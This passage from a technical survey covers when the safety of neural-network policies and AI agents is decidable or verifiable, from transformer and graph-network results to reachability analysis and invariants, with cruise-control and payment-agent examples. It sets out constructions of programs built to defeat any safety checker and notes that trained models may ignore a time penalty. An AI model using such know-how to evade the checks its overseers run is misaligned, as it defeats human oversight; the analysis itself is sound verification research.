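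3. Small ReLU networks in the same layer compare the fetched tiles with the rules.
4. The fourth layer combines the results at the last position, which gives the output.

An attention head can fetch the tile at position t by giving each position j the score −|t − j|. This score is highest at j = t, so hardmax selects only that position.

In the previous section's proof, the controller carries out the computation itself. Here the encoder only checks a finished record of a computation, and four layers are enough for that. The undecidability comes from asking whether a correct record exists anywhere among infinitely many inputs. The numbers involved grow only polynomially with the length of the input, so the result still holds if the encoder's precision is limited to a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of that length.

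If the assessor limits the length of the input, the question becomes decidable, because an algorithm can try every input up to the limit. It is also decidable for inputs of any length if the encoder stores every number in a fixed number of bits and so can distinguish only finitely many situations. Sälzer and colleagues show that if such an encoder accepts a very long input, one can remove stretches of that input without changing the output until its length is at most exponential in the size of the encoder. This argument applies to encoders whose position information repeats with a fixed period, whether they use hardmax or softmax, the function that deployed models use and that gives every position some weight. It places the question in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a yes in exponential time. With arbitrary position information, the question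 remains decidable but is at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, so no algorithm can always answer it in polynomial time.

Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the undecidability result holds for softmax without a fixed number of bits. They also do not cover transformers with a decoder, which generates text one piece at a time and takes each piece back as input. Earlier work showed that encoder-decoder transformers can simulate any Turing machine, so nearly every question about their behaviour is undecidable in the idealised setting. A chat model that generates text and takes it back as input without limit falls in the same category as controllers in a loop.

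### Graphs of any size

A graph network takes as input a set of nodes and the connections between them, such as bank accounts and the payments that link them. Each node starts with a label, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, a small ReLU network computes a node's new label from its old one and the sum of its neighbours' labels. A graph classifier adds up the final labels of all nodes to classify the whole graph, while a node classifier classifies one chosen node.

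Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide, for every graph classifier, whether some graph produces a given output. They reduced Post's Correspondence Problem to this question. An instance of Post's problem is a list of pairs of words. A solution is a sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, in which the first words joined together spell the same text as the second words. For the pairs (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution because both sides spell aabbaaabb. No algorithm can decide for every list whether a solution exists.

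A graph can represent a solution as two chains of nodes, one for each side, with a node for every letter. Connections between the chains mark where each pair begins, and extra nodes help enforce the rules. The conditions for a correct solution become linear conditions on each node and the sum of its neighbours. For each condition, the classifier computes a number that is 0 if the condition holds and positive if it fails. The total over all nodes is 0 exactly when the graph represents a solution. As with the transformer, the network only checks whether its input contains a solution.

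For node classifiers, the question is decidable if no node may have more than a fixed number of neighbours. A network with k layers classifies a node using only the nodes within k steps of it, so only trees of depth k need to be considered. The limit on neighbours means these trees have finitely many shapes. For each shape, the computation unrolls into an ordinary ReLU network, which the one-pass method can check. Sälzer and Lange point out that this no longer works if the requirement can include a node connected to every other node, because that node can then gather information about the entire graph.

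*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) proves that several such questions about graph networks are decidable, even without limiting the number of neighbours, when the activation function is constant beyond some threshold in each direction, as in a ReLU capped at 1. If the starting labels are 0s and 1s and the weights are rational, a neuron with such an activation function can output only finitely many different values, however many neighbours a node has. The proof translates these networks into a logic that can count neighbours and for which an algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Some of the results fail for ordinary ReLU, which has no upper limit.

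### Agents that write and run programs

The first section's construction shows that safety is undecidable for an agent that may run any program. In that construction, a program simulates a machine M on an input w and takes the forbidden action only if M halts. Pérez-Acle credits it to Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it in 2021 to argue that no algorithm could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. The argument applies to anything that can run arbitrary code, intelligent or not, including an office macro, as long as nothing limits its time and memory.

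The construction also works for a single frozen agent if the question covers every input the agent could receive. Suppose the payment agent runs any script that a supplier attaches to an invoice. Every pair of M and w then corresponds to an invoice, so no algorithm can decide for every invoice whether the agent will eventually pay the wrong account. An agent that can only fill in fields on a fixed form cannot run M, so this proof does not apply to it.

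Pérez-Acle's main theorem covers three requirements on programs. "Confirmable" in the table means semi-decidable.

| Requirement | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a given action | Yes, by running the program | No |
| Publish the same output whichever value a secret bit has | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

The first section gave the proofs for the first and third requirements. For secrecy, Pérez-Acle uses two programs. One simulates machine M on input w and publishes the secret bit if the simulation ends, so it keeps the secret exactly when M never halts. The other publishes 0 immediately if the secret bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it first simulates M on w and publishes 0 only if the simulation ends. This program violates secrecy exactly when M never halts, because only then does its output depend on the bit. An algorithm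 that confirmed all compliant programs, or all violators, could confirm every case in which a machine never halts, which no algorithm can do. Both secrecy proofs assume an observer who reads what the program publishes but cannot measure time or tell a stopped program from a slow one.

For other requirements on visible behaviour, Pérez-Acle gives a simple test based on whether a program that runs forever and never does anything visible would comply. No algorithm can confirm every program that has the same status, compliant or violating, as this silent program. To see why, let q be a program with the opposite status, and let a new program silently simulate M on w and then behave like q if the simulation ends. The new program has the silent program's status exactly when M never halts on w. For example, suppose the payment agent must contact the auditor at least once. The silent program violates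 this requirement, so no algorithm can confirm every violation. An algorithm can confirm compliance, because a single message to the auditor permanently satisfies the requirement.

Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty is atypical and comes from programs designed to defeat a checker.

### Programs whose safety depends on open problems

The first section's Goldbach program is safe if and only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so certifying it would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. A weaker form of the conjecture uses the Liouville function λ(n), which is −1 if n has an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, and 1 if it has an even number. In this form, every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers with the value −1. This is weaker because every prime has the value −1, but so do some other numbers,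 such as 8 and 12. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the weaker form, and the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof, according to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. The best earlier result covered only sufficiently large even numbers and relied on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A program that searches for a counterexample to the weaker form, and acts if it finds one, can therefore now be certified safe. The original conjecture was still open at the time of the report, so the Goldbach program could not be.

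Pérez-Acle's further claim that the Collatz conjecture would serve as well as Goldbach's is doubtful. The Collatz rule halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1, and the conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. If some number produced an endlessly growing sequence, the conjecture would be false, but a program following that sequence might never be able to conclude this and act, so the program could still be safe. Collatz is a much better fit for the requirement to answer every request, because a program that receives n, applies the rule repeatedly and answers when it reaches 1 meets that requirement exactly when the conjecture is true.

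### Rice's theorem and agents with a budget

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies Rice's theorem to artificial general intelligence as a property of agents that interact with an environment. Majumdar defines this property relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget that limits the agent's computation, memory, training samples, time and tool use. Majumdar argues that the property depends only on behaviour, and that some agents have it while others lack it. If so, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide which agents have it. The argument would also apply to a safety property that met these conditions.

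The proof of Rice's theorem needs a program that can simulate an arbitrary machine M for as long as M runs. An agent with a fixed computation budget cannot do this, so the proof does not carry over to the class of agents that Majumdar considers. In some cases the conclusion is false. If there are finitely many tasks, each with finitely many steps and possible observations and with rational probabilities, a computer can work through every way each task could go and calculate the agent's scores exactly. The hypotheses of Majumdar's theorem allow this case. The property might still be undecidable for some infinite families of tasks, but showing that would need a different proof.

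Some requirements would become undecidable again if the budget grew with the task. An agent could simulate M for as many steps as the task's budget allowed and take a forbidden action if M halted in that time. It would then be safe on tasks of every size exactly when M never halts. Majumdar's definition allows failure on a small share of tasks, so even this change would not directly prove the stated theorem. With no budget at all, the result is a standard application of Rice's theorem.

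Majumdar also concludes that an agent cannot certify its own general intelligence, and that self-improvement plans relying on such certification are "ill-posed". These conclusions would not follow even without the problem of the budget, because a theorem about a whole class of agents does not prevent an agent from proving something about itself or one particular successor. An agent improving itself could discard any successor for which it found no proof.

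### Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* to argue that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical string of a million random digits has no program much shorter than itself.

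In Hasan's set-up, x records one decision: the input, the policy's output and the requirement. P(x) is the statement that the output meets the requirement on that input. The theorem covers any formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For all sufficiently large n, such a theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it could, a short program could go through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then output that x. The program only has to contain the theory and n, so its length is a constant plus roughly the logarithm of n. For large n this is less than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

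The proof is correct, but it is essentially a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, with P(x) added. It shows that the theory cannot prove that x is complex. Hasan infers that some safe decisions of high complexity cannot be certified, but that would require P(x) itself to be unprovable. Suppose the cruise control must never command more than 2 metres per second squared, and its input includes a million digits of random sensor noise. Comparing 1.5 with 2 proves that an output of 1.5 complies, however complex the noise is. Whenever an algorithm can check a requirement on a single decision, any theory that can verify finite calculations proves P(x) for every compliant decision.

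The theorem does not support Hasan's recommendation that each decision come with its own proof of compliance, though this may well be good engineering. If P(x) cannot be proved in a theory, no proof in that theory can accompany the decision.

Pérez-Acle does establish a valid limit involving length. For every certifier of n bits that never passes an unsafe program, there is a safe program of about n bits that it fails to pass. This is the self-referring program from the first section, which contains only the certifier and a fixed amount of extra code. A larger certifier can pass more safe programs, but the smallest one it misses is never much larger than the certifier.

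### Finding the result for a given policy

For each result, the table lists the question addressed and the assumption required. An assessor cannot rely on a result if their system does not meet its assumption.

| Policy | Question | Status | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Can one pass give a forbidden output? | Decidable | Fixed input size and linear conditions |
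| Network with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(ReLU(x) + 1) | Can one pass give a forbidden output? | Open, equivalent to Tarski's problem | Exact real numbers and no tolerance for error |
| Transformer encoder with hardmax | Does it accept any input? | Undecidable | Inputs of any length, and precision that grows with length |
| Transformer encoder with fixed-width numbers | Does it accept any input? | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard with arbitrary position information | A fixed number of bits for every value |
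| Graph classifier with ReLU | Does any graph give a certain output? | Undecidable | Graphs of any size with sufficiently rich labels |
| Node classifier with ReLU | Does any graph give a certain output at a node? | Decidable | A limit on the number of neighbours |
| Neural-network controller in a loop | Does it ever reach a forbidden state? | Undecidable | Unlimited steps and exact numbers of unlimited size or precision |
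| Agent that runs arbitrary programs | Does it ever take a forbidden action? | Undecidable, but violations are confirmable | Unlimited time and memory |
| Agent that runs arbitrary programs | Does it keep a secret, or answer every request? | Undecidable, with neither side confirmable | Unlimited time and memory |
| Agent with a fixed budget | Does it perform well enough across a family of tasks? | Depends on the tasks, and decidable in simple cases | Rice's theorem does not apply |
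| Any policy, one recorded decision | Did this output meet the requirement? | Decidable | An algorithm can check the requirement on a single decision |

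## What finite memory and time limits change

Each undecidability proof assumes that at least one of steps, memory, numerical precision or input length is unlimited. Deployed policies run on computers with a fixed amount of memory, usually for a limited time, so every yes-or-no question about their behaviour is decidable. This is the strongest objection to applying the theorems to real systems, and it is correct. How much decidability helps an assessor depends on how long the deciding algorithm takes.

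### Why a finite closed loop is decidable

A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. Suppose the policy and the plant both run on such a computer, as they do in a simulator, and each state determines the next. Within 2ⁿ steps the loop must return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. An algorithm can therefore run the loop for 2ⁿ steps, and if no forbidden state has appeared by then, none ever will.

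If the vehicle ahead may brake at any moment, a state of the cruise control can have several successors. The algorithm then starts with the initial states, keeps adding successors it has not yet seen, and stops when none are left. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that this search is a proof, not a test, because the list of states is complete. They add that nobody can carry it out for a real machine with billions of bits.

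Even a small system can have too many states to check one by one. The cruise control's two speeds and its gap, stored as 64-bit numbers, allow 2¹⁹² states, about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

| State variables | Number of states | Time at a billion states per second |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 2³² | 4 seconds |
| One 64-bit number | 2⁶⁴ | 585 years |
| Three 64-bit numbers | 2¹⁹² | 2 × 10⁴¹ years |

These figures are upper limits, and a particular loop may repeat much sooner. Machine A, the safe controller from the section on neural-network controllers, adds 1 to the counter c₀ at every second step. With exact arithmetic, it never repeats a state. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, so the counter stays there and the loop repeats after about 2⁵⁴ steps. At a billion steps per second, a simulation would prove machine A safe in about 208 days. The invariant that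 pc is 0 or 1 and c₁ is 0 proves this in a few lines, and rounding does not affect that proof because it uses only small numbers.

Limited precision does not make a single pass through a network easier to check either. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that this check remains NP-complete when the network uses a fixed number of bits. They also correct a common misreading of an earlier result, that limited precision makes the check harder. That result depends on a richer language for requirements, which can refer to individual bits, and on choosing the number of bits separately from the network.

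### What counts as memory

Limiting a policy's own memory is not enough to make its safety decidable if the policy can write to something outside itself and read it back. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small controllers that move around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For one task, the training data came from a hand-written controller with 15 internal states that can run any Turing machine whose program is written on the grid. The data consisted of 75 recordings of this controller's actions, without its internal states, and covered five programs on inputs of at most five symbols. The trained network, which had 4,335 parameters, also ran five programs that were not in the training data and passed tests on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tried.

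Papazov and colleagues extracted finite-state controllers from trained networks of this kind and proved that they simulate every Turing machine correctly, on inputs of any length. This proof of correctness also implies that no algorithm can decide, for every initial content of the grid, whether such a controller ever stops. The question is undecidable even though the controller's own memory is tiny, because the grid has no limit. A payment agent that can always rent more storage is in the same position.

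An exhaustive search must also account for the plant. The gap between two real cars varies continuously, so the search needs either a finite model of the road or a way to handle whole regions of states at once. Its result then applies to the car only as far as the model is accurate.

Undecidability also returns if one guarantee has to cover every possible memory size, for the same reason it does when an agent's budget grows with the task. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches this conclusion from a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot and argues that an AI that rewrites itself needs such a guarantee. The AI needs one only if nothing limits the memory of later versions. If a company fixes the size of its server for this version and all later ones, the problem is finite again.

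### The budget theorem

Exhaustive search takes a long time, and Pérez-Acle proves that no algorithm can read a program's text and determine what the program will do within its time limit both quickly and correctly in every case. His budget theorem concerns only a program's first T steps. Running the program for T steps always gives the right answer, and every always-correct checker needs about that long on some program.

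The proof takes any checker D and constructs a program d to defeat it:

1. The program d obtains a copy of its own text, which a standard construction makes possible.
2. It runs D on that text, with the limit T.
3. If D's answer is "safe", d takes the forbidden action. If the answer is "unsafe", d stops without taking it.

Suppose D takes t steps to answer. Running D inside d may slow it down by some constant factor c, and acting on the answer takes a few more steps, say s. If ct + s is at most T, then d acts within the limit and D's answer is wrong either way. An always-correct checker must therefore satisfy

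t > (T − s)/c

This leaves out a small term for the length of the input. With a limit T of a million steps and c = 10, the checker D needs roughly 100,000 steps. The program d is short because T written in binary has only about log₂ T digits. Raising T to 2⁸⁰ adds only about 60 bits to d, but D then needs about 2⁸⁰/c steps.

A slow enough checker D avoids the contradiction, because the program d uses up its T steps while D is still running. It therefore does nothing forbidden within the limit, and "safe" is the correct answer. But if nothing stops d after T steps, it will eventually get that answer and take the forbidden action. So a certificate for T steps is only useful if something stops the program at that point.

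Running a program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot affect anything outside, takes about T steps of computation. Pérez-Acle concludes that, in the worst case, an always-correct check of the program's text cannot be faster than this by more than a constant factor. A check that beats this limit on every program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer, and conservative checks decline.

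### Programs that fit in m bits

A program with at most m bits of memory repeats a state within 2ᵐ steps, so if it has not taken the forbidden action by then, it never will. Pérez-Acle sets T = 2ᵐ in the budget theorem and concludes that checking a machine with m bits can take on the order of 2ᵐ steps.

This argument has a gap because the program d has to run the checker, which may need more than m bits, so d may not be one of the programs that fit in m bits. The theorem does show that a checker needs about 2ᵐ steps if it must be right about the first 2ᵐ steps of every program, however much memory the program uses.

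Pérez-Acle's second bound, on memory, is sound for checkers that only have to be right about m-bit programs. If D used much less than m bits, d would fit in m bits and D would be wrong about it, so a checker needs at least about m bits. Roughly 2m bits are enough to check a program with a fixed input: m to hold the program's state during a simulation, and m to count up to 2ᵐ steps.

Complexity theory provides evidence that such checks take a very long time. Deciding whether an m-bit program ever reaches a given state is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Most complexity theorists assume that some of these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

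The same difficulty applies to neural-network controllers. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". A network can therefore carry out one step of an m-bit computer, and running it in a closed loop can carry out the whole computation. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide safety for all such controllers, even though each has finitely many states.

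### Simulations on adversarial and random programs

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated the program for the full time limit of T steps, and two others stopped after T/2 and √T steps. A fourth searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction, and a fifth judged programs by their length. Of the last three, one always answered "safe", one always answered "unsafe" and one flipped a coin. The checker that used the full limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. Against the checker that stopped halfway, the program took the forbidden action three steps after the halfway point. The theorem guarantees this kind of result, so the experiment shows the construction working but adds no independent evidence.

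A second experiment measured how often short tests miss unsafe programs among ordinary ones. Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine with three registers. Of these 2.2 million programs, 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs at length 4, but 30.2% of those at length 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

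These error rates exclude programs whose true status he could not establish. He labelled a program only if it halted, repeated a state or met some other condition that settled its status, so the excluded programs could include some with very late violations.

Longer tests did not remove the errors about secrecy. The test compared what a program published for each value of a secret bit. At every limit from 64 steps upwards, it wrongly failed up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that all of them came from programs that publish the same endless sequence for both values of the bit but at different speeds, so one run is ahead of the other wherever the test stops.

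The experiment shows that hard cases are rare among random sequences of instructions. It doesn't give a failure rate for trained policies, and Pérez-Acle notes the same limit for deployed agents. When a random program breaks the requirement, it usually does so in its first few steps. Training tends to remove early, frequent failures, so those that remain may be late or rare. If developers keep only the policies that pass a check, those policies are no longer a random sample with respect to that check.

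ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn, provides some direct evidence about trained policies. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. They found an average of about 17 near-collisions per batch when the two aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 per batch, or about seven in 150 million encounters, when their altitudes were converging. In those few cases, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second. A systematic search found a near-collision at 964 feet per second that random testing had missed.

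### Architectures guaranteed to halt

If unlimited running time causes undecidability, one response is to build only systems that always stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose this for AI in general in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. A single pass through an ordinary network always finishes, so an algorithm can check its behavior on all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. Running the network in a loop, as when an agent keeps calling a language model until the task is done, removes the guarantee that it will finish. Melo and colleagues suggest restoring that guarantee with a global step counter that forces the agent to stop.

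A finite search can still be impossible in practice. A machine with a million bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, while one suggested limit for a practical search is on the order of 2⁸⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ is too many for most purposes, because checking that many states at a million billion per second would take about 38 years.

Melo and colleagues also claim that other properties become decidable once halting is guaranteed, but that guarantee alone is not enough. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that simulates a machine M for n steps on input n, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The program stops on every input, though its running time grows with n, and no algorithm can decide for every M whether it ever outputs 1. A single step limit for all inputs, which the step counter provides, solves the problem because a program that stops within K steps can read at most K symbols, which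 leaves finitely many cases to check.

Their other suggestion is to train the system on an objective with a time penalty that grows until continuing is worse than stopping. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, which it would be for a system that perfectly maximised the objective. However, their paper begins from the concern that a trained model may pursue something other than its training objective. Such a model might ignore the penalty, whereas a counter outside the model would stop it regardless of what it had learned.

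Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. A program can take a forbidden action in its first step and then stop. Stopping can also be dangerous. If the cruise control reaches its step limit at 30 metres per second, the car keeps moving, and something else must take over the controls. The payment agent may have scheduled a transfer or started another program before it stopped, so the counter has to cover everything the agent schedules or starts.

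### Is the bound small enough to search?

When the number of cases is manageable, an assessor can search them for failures, as Bak and Tran did with the ACAS Xu networks. They rounded the aircraft's position, speed and heading before passing them to the networks, so only finitely many inputs were possible. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, had already used rounding to check single passes through these networks by running every possible input. To cover the closed loop, Bak and Tran divided the collision states into small regions and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path from an ordinary starting position to a collision.

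For the full range of speeds, the search found collisions within a minute, and these also occurred in the original system without rounding. When the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. The proof assumes perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed, and checks separation only once per second. It applies to an aircraft that uses the rounded inputs, not to the original prototype.

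For another system, an assessor can ask three questions:

1. Does something enforce a limit on the length of a run, or on all the memory the policy can use, including outside storage? Either is enough for decidability if the inputs are also limited.
2. Is there a limit on the inputs, including the starting states and whatever arrives during a run?
3. How many cases do these limits leave, and how long does each one take to check?

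Suppose the cruise control's designers round both speeds to the nearest half metre per second, up to 50, and the gap to the nearest half metre, up to 200. That leaves 101 × 101 × 401, or about 4.1 million, combinations. Searching them all is realistic if the deployed network receives the rounded values and the analysis covers every true state that rounds to each combination.

Language models read text in short pieces called tokens. If the payment agent accepts prompts of up to 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible full-length prompts, not counting any programs the agent might write. Limits on memory and time make the agent's safety decidable, but a search through every case would never finish. The company needs either a proof that covers all these cases without listing them or a restriction on what the agent can do.

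## What to prove about a policy before deployment

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without listing them, but an assessor must first choose what to prove. For the cruise control, the claim might concern a single decision, the first twenty seconds of driving, or all driving from then on. Wider claims are more useful but harder to prove.

| Claim | Main cost | What a failed attempt produces |
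|---|---|---|
| One decision is acceptable for every input in a region | Computing time, exponential in the worst case | An input that breaks the requirement, or a timeout |
| The loop reaches no forbidden state within k steps | Bounds that widen from step to step | A possible violation, which may not be real, or a lack of memory |
| The loop never reaches a forbidden state | Finding an invariant | A step that leaves the proposed set, perhaps from a state that never occurs |

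Designers can also make the proof easier, by training a simpler kind of policy or by turning away any policy they cannot prove safe.

### One decision over a region of inputs

Suppose the cruise control must never accelerate when the gap is below five metres, at any combination of speeds up to 50 metres per second. We could verify this by checking every possible set of hidden neurons that output 0, but a network with 300 hidden neurons may have up to 2³⁰⁰ such sets. The problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time on every network.

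The problem belongs to NP because, given the right pattern, a single linear program finds an input that breaks the requirement. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, which we can show by translating logical satisfiability into it. The task in satisfiability is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause, such as "p₁ or not p₂ or p₃", is true.

Give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. For each variable, the network computes

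bᵢ = xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

which is 0 if xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between. For the clause above it computes

c = ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

When the inputs are 0s and 1s, this term is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The output is the sum of all these terms, so it can be 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The network needs only one hidden layer. A verifier that could quickly determine whether such a network ever outputs 0 could also quickly solve every satisfiability problem, and therefore every problem in NP.

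Practical verifiers use branch and bound, which tries to settle many patterns at once. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three hidden neurons that is small enough to work through by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so y is the larger of the two inputs. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and y must stay below 1.5. The verifier starts by bounding each neuron separately. The first outputs at most 2, the second at most 1 and the third at least 0, which gives y ≤ 3. This bound is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the first neuron is active.

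- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first neuron outputs 0, and the same kind of bound gives y ≤ 1.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₂. In both halves the network is now linear and simplifies to y = x₁, which is at most 1.

The proof needs only three cases, whereas a full enumeration would check eight patterns. If a bound had stayed above 1.5 after all three neurons were settled, linear programming would have found an actual input that violated the requirement. The procedure therefore always ends with a proof or a counterexample unless someone stops it early.

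The number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how long verification takes. Only neurons that are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others need splitting, so a large network over a tiny region may be easier to verify than a small one over its whole range. The time can also vary widely for a single network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) studied a network that played the video game Pong from seven numbers. They used the verifier Reluplex to check how far the inputs could move from a given point before the chosen action changed. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four points, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

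Current verifiers compete every year at VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition aims to compare the tools' scalability and speed objectively, and the organisers run every tool on standard hardware (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

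A cruise control proven never to accelerate within five metres of the vehicle ahead can still reach that distance too fast to stop in time.

### A fixed number of steps

To cover several steps, an assessor can work out every state the closed loop could be in after each one. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define these sets by a recursion, in which X₀ is the set of initial states and f is one step of the loop:

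R₀ = X₀

Rₖ₊₁ = f(Rₖ)

The set f(Rₖ) contains every state that one step can produce from a state in Rₖ. The exact sets soon become too complicated to compute, so tools replace them with larger sets that contain them and have a simple shape, such as boxes. If the larger sets contain no forbidden state, neither do the exact ones, and the loop is safe for the steps computed. If a larger set contains a forbidden state, the loop may be able to reach it, or the state may lie only in the part that the tool added.

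The added part can grow quickly. Consider a plant with one state variable, x′ = x + u, and a policy that sets u = −x/2. A ReLU network can compute this policy exactly, and the loop halves x at every step. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and a tool computes the range of u separately, as −½ to ½. If the tool then adds the two ranges, it gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for x′. The upper end comes from x = 1 and u = ½, but the policy chooses ½ only when x is −1. After ten steps the tool's bound is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

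Splitting the range in two stops the bound from growing. For x between 0 and 1, the action is between −½ and 0, so x′ is between −½ and 1. The negative half is the mirror image, so x′ stays between −1 and 1 overall. With four pieces, the bound shrinks to ±0.75. Everett and colleagues combine splitting with linear bounds that keep track of which action goes with which state. They report bounds with a fifth of the excess of the best earlier method, computed in 1/150 of the time, and they also applied their method to a system with 270 state variables.

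Another remedy is to describe the current state as a function of the initial one. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the error. In the example above, the polynomial after k steps is x₀/2ᵏ, with no error to accumulate. But polynomials in many variables take a lot of computation. In the paper's comparison with six other tools, on plants with up to 12 state variables, POLAR-Express was the fastest and most precise overall. In 2026, participants in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, applied four tools to 12 neural-network control problems.

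A proof for k steps is complete if the task ends within k steps, as a parking manoeuvre might. The cruise control makes ten decisions a second, so a proof for 200 steps covers only twenty seconds. A policy that passes could still cause a collision after that.

### Unlimited time

An invariant, like the one that proved machine A safe, removes the time limit. Written as a set of states, it must meet three conditions:

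1. It contains every initial state.
2. It contains no forbidden state.
3. From any state in the set, one step of the loop leads to a state in the set.

The loop starts inside the set and no step can take it out, so it never reaches a forbidden state.

For a simple cruise control, let g be the gap in metres and r the closing speed, which is how much faster the car is than the vehicle ahead. The vehicle ahead drives at a constant speed. The policy is a network with a single neuron, u = −ReLU(r), so the car brakes by 1 metre per second squared for every metre per second of closing speed. With ten decisions a second, the loop is

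r′ = r + 0.1u

g′ = g − 0.1r − 0.005u

The gap starts between 20 and 50 metres and the closing speed between 0 and 8 metres per second. The forbidden states are those with g ≤ 0.

The obvious candidate, "the gap is positive", meets the first two conditions but fails the third. If the gap is 0.5 metres and the closing speed is 8, the next gap is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.04 = −0.26. The candidate fails because it includes too many states, such as this one, which the car never reaches from any permitted start. The failure therefore does not make the policy unsafe.

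A smaller set works: all states with r ≥ 0 and g − r ≥ 5. At the start, g − r is at least 20 − 8 = 12, so the first condition holds. Every state in the set has a gap of at least 5 metres, so the second holds. For the third, r ≥ 0 means that u = −r, and the equations become

r′ = 0.9r

g′ = g − 0.095r

g′ − r′ = (g − r) + 0.005r

The closing speed stays at or above 0 and g − r never falls, so the next state is also in the set. This car therefore never hits the vehicle ahead.

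The proof relies on the vehicle ahead keeping a constant speed. Suppose that vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared when the car is 5 metres behind it and moving at the same speed. After one step, r is 0.8 and g is 4.96, so g − r has dropped to 4.16 and the state is outside the set. A proof that allows for braking needs a different invariant and perhaps a different policy.

A barrier certificate is a function B that describes such a set with a formula. B is at most 0 on the initial states, positive on the forbidden ones, and does not increase when the loop takes a step. In the example, B = 5 + r − g meets these conditions for all states with r ≥ 0, where it falls by 0.005r at each step.

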